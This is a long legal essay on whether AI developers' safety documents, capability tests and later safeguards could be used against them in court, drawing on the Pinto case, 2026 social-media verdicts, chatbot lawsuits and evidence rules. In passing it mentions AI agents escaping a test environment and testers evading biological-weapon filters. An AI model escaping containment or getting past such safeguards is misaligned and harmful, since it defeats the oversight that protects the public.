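The best-known document in the Pinto story is a different one, a Ford memorandum that many people misremember. In it, Ford estimated the benefit of preventing certain fires at $49.5 million, counting $200,000 for each of 180 deaths along with injuries and burned vehicles. It estimated the cost at $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had delayed fixing the Pinto because an internal cost-benefit analysis found that the changes were not profitable.

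The calculation does not support that account. Mother Jones (1977) reprinted it with its title, which refers to the "Static Rollover Test", but the Grays' car did not roll over. The calculation covered 12.5 million vehicles, including 1.5 million light trucks, while Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road at just over two million. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in a 1991 article that the legal blog Overlawyered recommends as the best resource on the case. According to WardsAuto's summary, Schwartz found that the memo concerned American vehicles in general and was meant for regulators, that it did not discuss Ford's liability to victims, and that it put a dollar value on life because the regulators did.

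Exhibit 125 is much better evidence against Ford, because it concerned Ford's own cars and a decision to wait. Even that document caused confusion. Ford complained on appeal that Grimshaw's lawyer had told jurors the exhibit showed a saving of $100 million, when $100 million was the estimated cost of meeting federal standards. The appeal court was not sure the lawyer had meant exhibit 125, and Ford had not objected at trial.

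The Ford memo's reputation should worry AI developers. On the memo's figures, the change was not worth its cost under Hand's formula, but the comparison itself appalled readers. The judges in *Grimshaw* also condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A claimant's lawyer could present Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company weighs benefits against risks, to jurors in much the same way. Anthropic's best protection would be to show that it had fully counted the harm to strangers and acted on the result.

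### The social media verdicts of 2026

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM sued Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube. She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers argued that the companies had failed to warn of the risks and had built features, such as autoplay, to keep people watching.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation, and Good Morning America (2026) reported that it held Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News'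 *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A company can be a substantial factor in an injury without being its only cause. That rule would help people injured by a terrorist who used an AI model, although they would still have to show that the model made a difference. The failure-to-warn theory would help them much less, because KGM or her parents might have acted on a warning, but most victims of a pathogen could not.

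The New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before. The state had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, so jurors had to decide whether Meta had broken that law and how many times, not whether it had been careless. According to MLex, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its internal research, much of which the company had kept secret. The state also alleged that Meta's employees and outside child-safety experts had repeatedly warned the company.

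The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience. It counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. That was less than a fifth of what the state wanted (WTOP, 2026). Meta said it would appeal (Fortune, 2026).

In a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards young people's mental health and to accept five years of supervised changes, including prominent risk disclosures and reports to the court twice a year. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) gives the total as $942 million.

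New Mexico's case against Meta may be the most useful precedent for California's suit against OpenAI, which also combines consumer protection and public nuisance claims. New Mexico won without proving negligence. But its case depended on the gap between what Meta said publicly and what it knew privately, and that gap is smaller for a developer that publishes its worst test results. Any incident records that contradict OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring would help California more than its published test results.

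Meta also argued that it was protected by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The judge in the New Mexico case rejected the argument, and the issue came up throughout the Los Angeles trial. AI developers would probably find this defence harder to use, because a chatbot writes its own answers.

A second Los Angeles trial could have tested the evidence again, but it ended during jury selection. Meta settled on October 30 (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled with two teenagers on November 2 (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Settlements like these give other courts no evidence of whether the claims had merit.

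### The chatbot suits

Several lawsuits against OpenAI depend on what the company knew about its safeguards or about a particular user. None appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the accounts below are allegations.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's safeguards before his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the parents prove that it loosened them, the earlier safeguards would be good evidence that stricter ones were practical. The parents would still have to show that stricter safeguards would probably have saved their son.

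The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, alleges that the company ignored warnings about one of its users. The suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make a similar accusation, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account before the attack. The province says the company should have reported what it knew.

Evidence that a company knew about a particular user could help claimants establish duty as well as breach, because a company that has identified a dangerous customer can act against that person. But a flag on the user's account doesn't prove that the company expected an attack. If its systems flag thousands of accounts and almost none of the users go on to hurt anyone, the important evidence is what staff read when they reviewed this user's account.

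After an AI-assisted catastrophe, the attacker's account history could therefore matter more than the system card. The table compares the kinds of knowledge in these cases with what a claimant might find at an AI developer.

| Case | What the company knew, or allegedly knew | Status | Nearest equivalent in an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw* | The tank leaked in its own crash tests | Upheld on appeal | Testers had already beaten the filter with the attacker's method |
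| KGM's suit | The platforms' design put young users at risk | Verdict under appeal | Weak, because most victims would not be users |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* | Internal research contradicted its public assurances | Verdict and court orders; Meta said it would appeal | Incident logs that contradict a published safety claim |
| *Raine* | It had loosened an existing safeguard | Alleged | Managers removed a filter before the release |
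| *Doe* and Tumbler Ridge | A particular user might be dangerous | Alleged | Staff had flagged the attacker's account |

A statement that a model might help someone build a biological weapon does not match any of these. It does not identify a failed safeguard or a dangerous person, and there are no earlier victims from which to estimate how likely the harm is.

### What punitive damages require

California allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. Ford argued that malice meant a wish to hurt someone. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a company acts with malice if it is aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them.

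The word "probable" matters to AI developers. The trial judge had asked jurors to consider whether Ford disregarded the "possible" results of its conduct. Ford objected that almost any design could be made safer, so a company would always be disregarding some possibility. The appeal court agreed that the rule should refer to probable results, but it upheld the verdict, partly because the plaintiffs had argued that injuries were virtually certain.

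A developer that wrote "we cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has acknowledged only a possibility. Even a more precise internal estimate might not be enough to support punitive damages. In the earlier illustration of Hand's formula, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 made it negligent to leave out a $15 million filter, but few people would call those odds probable. The developer could therefore owe compensation but not punitive damages. Claimants would answer that knowingly accepting such a chance of mass death is itself a conscious disregard of other people's safety. *Grimshaw* does not settle that argument, because the case did not involve a very unlikely disaster.

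The claimant's burden is also heavier now. Ford unsuccessfully asked the court to require "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, but California's legislature adopted that standard in 1987. Claimants must now do more than show that malice was more likely than not. They must also show that an officer, director or managing agent of the corporation was at fault. At Ford, the crash-test results had gone up the chain of command to the people who approved the car. Since senior executives sign off on risk reports at AI companies, claimants may find this requirement easier to meet than the others.

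Following a recognised standard often defeats a claim for punitive damages because, as Hurwitz and Lu found, courts treat it as evidence against conscious disregard. But it did not protect Ford in the Pinto case. One of Ford's experts testified that the car met all federal regulations, and the 20-mile-an-hour crash rule that the design failed was only a proposal when Ford tested it. The punitive award still survived, because Ford's own tests had shown what would happen to the people inside. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its staff had reported that a required filter was easy to evade, even if its framework did not require a better one.

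Lilly Gray's family sought punitive damages but could not recover them, because California does not allow them in relatives' wrongful death claims. Her estate could have sought them because she lived for a few days after the crash. Many victims of a pathogen would also survive for days or weeks, so their estates might have claims that the estates of people killed instantly would not.

The court punished Ford mainly because a manufacturer might otherwise find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix a defect. That reason is weaker for a catastrophe, where compensation alone could exceed everything the developer owns. A large punitive award to the first plaintiff to win might then leave less money for other victims.

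## Can the documents be kept from a jury, and should they be?

A developer that expects its own documents to hurt its case at trial will ask the judge to exclude them. It will usually fail to exclude anything it wrote before the harm. It has a better chance of excluding evidence of safeguards it added afterwards, and work its lawyers commissioned because they expected a lawsuit.

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal trials, and at least 42 states have codes modelled on them, according to McQuillan's *Limiting Limited Liability* (2023). California has its own Evidence Code, which differs on some points that matter to AI developers.

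### A company's own words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove its truth. Courts normally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. But under federal Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. The rule also covers statements the party authorised or adopted, and statements its employees made about their work while employed.

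A system card easily qualifies as the company's own statement. So does an engineer's email calling a filter weak, if the filter was part of the engineer's job. A post the engineer wrote after leaving the company does not. California is stricter and generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company.

An internal safety report hurt Pan American World Airways in court after one of its planes hit a mountainside in Bali in April 1974, killing everyone on board. The airline had been preparing the long report on its safety problems before the crash, and it was dated one day afterward. Seven of the eight people who wrote it were experienced Pan Am crew members. In *In Re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that jurors could treat the report as the airline's own statement. The jury found Pan Am's management guilty of wilful misconduct for entrusting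 the flight to its captain, and that finding helped lift a treaty limit of $75,000 per passenger. A developer's internal safety review could similarly support a claim for punitive damages.

Findings by outside testers such as SecureBio are less straightforward to admit, because the testers are not the developer's employees. A claimant could argue that the developer adopted the findings by publishing them in its card and relying on them. If that argument failed, the claimant could still offer the findings to show that the developer had been warned. The hearsay rule does not exclude a warning offered for that purpose, because it is evidence of notice whether or not it was correct.

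Developers cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to admit their own statements. If OpenAI offered the Astra card to prove that its safeguards worked, the card would be hearsay, and OpenAI would need another exception or live testimony from the people who ran the tests. But Rule 106 limits selective quotation. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that jurors hear any other part that fairness requires, even over a hearsay objection. If a claimant read out the High label on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could probably insist that jurors also hear that it lacked "definitive evidence" for that label.

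### When prejudice outweighs value

A judge may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion "substantially" outweighs the evidence's value as proof. This high threshold favours admission. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it is damaging, so a card that describes the danger that killed the victims would almost certainly reach the jury.

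Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world is a better candidate for exclusion. In a case about a hacked hospital, it would prove little about OpenAI's safeguards and might frighten jurors into punishing the company for a different danger. Results from a "helpful-only" model are good evidence of what the model can do, but they also need care because jurors could easily assume the public version answered the same questions.

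Hurwitz and Lu describe a related worry that jurors will mistake technical standards for law. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, an Ohio court excluded a published standard on hammers because jurors might have thought it bound the person using the hammer. Judges more often admit such evidence with an explanation. When lawyers began offering X-rays in the 1890s, doctors objected that jurors would not understand the images' limits. Courts admitted the X-rays anyway and required experts to explain them.

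Under Rule 105, if evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, the judge must tell jurors about that limit when a party asks. A New York judge might let jurors use an unusually strict safety framework to decide what the developer knew, but not what reasonable care required.

### What an expert may say about a capability test

Few jurors could interpret the Astra card without help. An expert would have to explain, for example, why OpenAI calculated some of the scores twice, and why neither result is the probability that a terrorist would succeed.

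Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expertise must help the jury, the facts must be sufficient, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. An opinion that Astra answered virology questions better than the average specialist should pass easily. An opinion that Astra therefore enabled a particular attack should pass only if the expert can also explain what the attacker asked, what the model answered, and how those answers helped with the laboratory work.

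The cases Hurwitz and Lu collected suggest how each side might attack the other's expert. In one, a judge criticised an expert for ignoring a standard test for exactly the hazard in dispute. A claimant's expert who had the attacker's logs but never ran them through the developer's filter would invite the same criticism. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, a judge let experts testify that a company had promoted its product as meeting a standard without testing whether it did. An expert could say much the same about a developer that advertised a safeguard it had never tried to break.

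Experts may rely on material that jurors cannot otherwise see, such as a rival's unpublished results, if specialists in the field would reasonably do so. Under Rule 703, the side that calls the expert can reveal that material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This test reverses the balance in Rule 403.

A judge can also use Rule 706 to appoint a neutral expert whom both sides may question. That could be valuable in an AI case, because many of the people who know most about capability tests work for developers or are paid by them.

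### A framework tightened after an attack

Anyone suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face would want to present the stricter test controls OpenAI announced in August as an admission that its earlier controls were careless.

Under Rule 407, if a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, claimants cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a danger for fear of losing a lawsuit. A later fix is also weak evidence of fault, because careful companies learn from accidents too. Revising a safety framework should count as a measure under the rule. The treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* cites a case in which a railway told staff, months after an accident, to enforce a policy against leaving rail cars near a crossing.

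The rule has exceptions. A claimant may use a later measure to contradict a witness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. OpenAI could therefore keep its August changes from the jury by conceding that stricter isolation had been possible in July. *§ 13.08 Admissibility for Other Purposes* notes that such an offer often settles the matter. But if OpenAI then argued that isolation would have been impractical, a judge might well decide that feasibility was still in dispute.

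California's section 1151 also bars later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", but it does not mention product defects. That omission decided *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was injured in 1964 as a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gear box, and three years after the accident the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. Jurors heard about the switch and awarded him $700,000. Justice Mosk upheld the verdict because section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, where a claimant need not prove carelessness. He thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep one piece of evidence out of court.

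Justice Clark dissented. He wrote that carmakers change hundreds of things every year, often to save money or increase sales, and that jurors who hear of only one change may treat it as a confession. The manufacturer had not contested that iron was feasible, and Ault could have proved feasibility another way, since some vehicles had iron gear boxes before the accident. The first jury had failed to agree, and Clark noted that Ault's lawyers constantly emphasised the switch to iron at the second trial. His objection is especially strong for AI developers, who revise their models and policies more often than carmakers change their vehicles.

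The date of the harm matters as much as the type of claim. Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the event that injured the claimant, according to the drafters' note reprinted in *2010 US Code* (2010). In the table, a hypothetical developer adds a safeguard in August, between two similar attacks.

| Purpose of the evidence | Suit over an attack in July | Suit over an attack in October |
|---|---|---|
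| To prove negligence | Excluded | Rule 407 does not apply |
| To prove that the safeguard was feasible | Admissible if the developer disputes it | Rule 407 does not apply |
| To prove a product defect under the federal rule | Excluded | Rule 407 does not apply |
| To prove strict liability for a defect under California's rule | Admissible, as Mosk held | Section 1151 does not apply |

A developer that tightens its framework and then fails to follow it is therefore in a much worse position after the second attack than after the first.

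Federal courts disagree about whether a later safety measure must respond to the claimant's injury to be excluded. McQuillan contrasts two medical device cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), an appeals court excluded a new warning label on a cooling device and called the maker's reason for the change irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a trial judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure, since otherwise even a change made ten years later could be excluded. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach, which would help claimants against AI developers because a revision that the developer had scheduled before an attack, or made for an unrelated reason, might be admissible.

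Courts also tend to distinguish a repair from the investigation that leads to it. In *Aircrash in Bali*, the Ninth Circuit cited two decisions that confine the rule to actual repairs and one that applies it to a later report. In *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), the court admitted the investigation in a report on a line-of-duty death but excluded the recommendations. Under that approach, jurors could read OpenAI's account of how its agents escaped without seeing the list of improvements that followed.

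The rule does little to keep out evidence of changes that the developer did not choose to make. After the Bali crash, the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Pan Am's safety, and the airline was legally required to cooperate. The Ninth Circuit held that admitting the agency's report did not punish Pan Am for a voluntary improvement. A claimant could make the same argument about a safeguard that a regulator ordered an AI company to install. The court also noted that other courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures, so jurors might hear that a rival had added a filter after the attack.

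Later incidents are different from later repairs. The court let Ault's experts discuss two other Scout gear boxes, one of which failed after his accident, because they were made of the same metal as his and the experts found similar damage. If OpenAI's agents escaped from the same test environment again in August, that could help prove the environment was faulty in July, but not that OpenAI knew about the fault then.

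### The privilege for self-criticism

A privilege goes further than the rules above because it can keep a document from the other side's lawyers as well as the jury. Companies have tried to establish one for "self-critical analysis", meaning candid reviews of their own conduct.

The privilege for self-critical analysis comes from a malpractice suit over the death of Frank Bredice in a Washington hospital in 1966. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed the death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.*, Judge Corcoran (1970) refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other constructively if a suggestion could become "a denunciation of a colleague's conduct" in court. Even then, exceptional necessity could overcome the privilege. The Environmental Law Reporter (1995) found that courts had widely adopted it for medical peer review, which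 most states also protect by statute. But federal courts disagree even about medical peer review. In 2001 Judge Smith, writing for a federal appeals court, declined to recognise a privilege for peer-review records that a doctor wanted from a hospital company.

Courts have been reluctant to apply the privilege outside medicine. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped in 1988 on what he said was oil from a leaking mooring fitting. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak, but the company handed over only heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings, and Dowling lost at trial. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.*, Judge Hall (1992) ordered a new trial. She held that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. She reasoned that companies hold such reviews to avoid lawsuits and protect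 their reputations, and would rarely stop just because a court might see the minutes.

Routine capability tests closely resemble those safety meetings. A published system card has an even weaker claim to the privilege, since courts that recognise it require the document to have been confidential.

Hall left open two arguments that a developer might use. She accepted that people may speak less freely when investigating an accident that has already happened. She also thought it might be unfair to make a company surrender damaging assessments that the government had required it to write. California and New York now require some developers to assess catastrophic risks.

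California's state courts currently recognize no privilege for a company's critical analysis of itself. Vibeke Cloud, a finance executive, sued Litton Industries for sex discrimination and requested the critical reviews of its hiring and promotion that federal rules required it to write. In *Cloud v. Superior Court*, Justice Epstein (1996) ordered Litton to produce them. He explained that only the Legislature can create a privilege in California, and that self-critical analysis was not among the 13 in the Evidence Code. The Legislature had protected hospital peer review by statute, which showed that it knew how to create this kind of protection. An AI developer sued in California state court would have to ask the Legislature for similar protection.

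### Putting lawyers in charge of testing

Developers could instead ask their lawyers to direct the testing. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Separate "work product" protection covers material prepared by or for a lawyer in anticipation of litigation. According to the National Law Review, courts consider whether a lawyer helped to produce a document and whether producing it was routine business when they decide if litigation was the main reason for it.

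Copying a lawyer on the results of a test that the safety framework requires before every release would not make those results privileged, because the test is routine business. A lawyer's memo on whether the results create a legal risk is privileged. But the privilege protects communications between lawyer and client, not the underlying facts, so engineers would still have to answer questions about what the model did.

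An investigation that outside counsel commissions after an attack has a much stronger claim to privilege. California can apply the privilege broadly. According to Horty Springer's summary of *Scripps Health v. Superior Court*, a state appeals court in 2003 protected hospital staff's reports on a patient who had died. The hospital's lawyers had marked the reports confidential, and staff wrote them under a risk-management plan connected to the hospital's self-insurance. A developer could set up a similar system for reporting incidents, but it would be harder to extend to the pre-release tests that engineers use to decide whether a model is safe.

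Keeping the documents secret may be difficult, and it can also weaken a developer's defence. Epstein rejected Litton's work-product claim partly because the company expected to show its reviews to federal officials, and a developer that gives its test results to regulators would face the same objection. A company also can't normally keep an investigation secret while relying on its thoroughness at trial, so a developer whose best defence is its testing will want jurors to see the tests.

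### Would liability make developers less candid?

The policy argument for exclusion is that companies will stop looking for dangers, or stop writing about them, if every finding can be used as evidence in court. Corcoran predicted that disclosing the hospital's reviews would end them, while Hall predicted that safety reviews would continue. Both were mostly reasoning about incentives. Corcoran had heard from one doctor, and Hall's main example was that carmakers kept testing after Ford's cost-benefit memo became notorious. That example shows that testing continued, but not whether companies tested less or wrote more guardedly than they otherwise would have.

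There is some evidence that companies word internal documents guardedly. McOmber (2014) discusses a General Motors training slide listing words that engineers were allegedly not supposed to use in internal reports. A company can keep testing while its staff learn to describe the results so blandly that senior managers miss the danger. For AI developers, this seems a more realistic risk than an end to testing, because they need tests to understand and sell their models.

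The public record from 2026 does not suggest that lawsuits silenced OpenAI. Florida quoted the company's GPT-4 report against it in June, and three months later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. California law required some disclosure by then, so the announcement does not prove that OpenAI would have been as open without the law. But the law did not prescribe a threshold or a test, and OpenAI could have described the results more vaguely. The public record would not show whether its staff stopped writing some things in internal messages.

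Choosing not to test is also risky, since it can itself be negligent and would leave the developer with little evidence of care to show a jury. Punitive damages give developers the strongest reason to stay ignorant, because these damages usually depend on what managers actually knew. A company that never looked might have to compensate victims but avoid punitive damages, unless the victims could prove that it had avoided looking on purpose. Executives could conclude from the verdicts against Meta, which depended partly on internal research, that they should either publish such research or not commission it.

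Exclusion would also harm people outside the courtroom. Hall pointed out that a company's reviews may show whether it knew of a hazard, thought it dangerous and sent anyone to fix it, and that without them a claimant could hardly prove malice. If developers published less, governments and security teams would lose warnings they can act on. For example, OpenAI's August warning about Astra gave other companies some time to prepare before the release.

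Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation benefits developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that good records of governance can reduce a company's liability. These informed opinions support the idea that a careful developer should keep records. They are less reassuring for developers whose records show carelessness, and those developers are the most likely to stop keeping them.

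### Narrower protections

Several compromises would protect candour without hiding what a developer knew. The most promising for investigations after an attack is the one in *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu*, which protects recommendations but not facts. Staff could recommend improvements freely, and victims could still find out what happened. A company might try to move awkward facts into the recommendations, so a judge would have to check how the material was divided.

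Courts could decide whether to admit evidence of safeguards added later by using the test Clark proposed in his dissent. They would admit it only if the disputed issue was important, the claimant had no other convenient way to prove it, and the need for the evidence outweighed the danger of misuse. A claimant suing an AI developer could often use a rival's existing filter as proof instead of the defendant's later safeguards.

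Some test results could help another attacker, which justifies keeping them from the public but not from the jury. Judges can issue protective orders that limit who sees sensitive material. For example, a court could let the experts examine a successful method for evading a biological filter and give jurors only what they need to decide whether the developer should have fixed the filter.

Kierans and colleagues propose a larger bargain based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents at the maximum insurance available to it. A federal body would certify AI developers that documented their risks properly, and a cap on liability would encourage them to take part. The cap would make developers less afraid that one candid memo could bankrupt them. But a cap does not reduce the harm, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge in the case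 of nuclear power. If damages exceeded the cap, victims would not be fully compensated unless the government paid the rest.

Legislators could also create a privilege for staff discussions about a model's dangers while keeping the test results and the release decision available to claimants. The trial judge in Dowling's case similarly protected the committee's deliberations but let Dowling question witnesses about the mooring fitting. But deliberations often contain the best evidence of actual notice. If an engineer warned at a meeting that a filter did not work and a manager released the model anyway, a privilege for the meeting would hide the fact that matters most to a claim for punitive damages. The evidence that liability discourages testing is too weak to justify losing such evidence, though it gives a fair reason to protect recommendations made after an attack.
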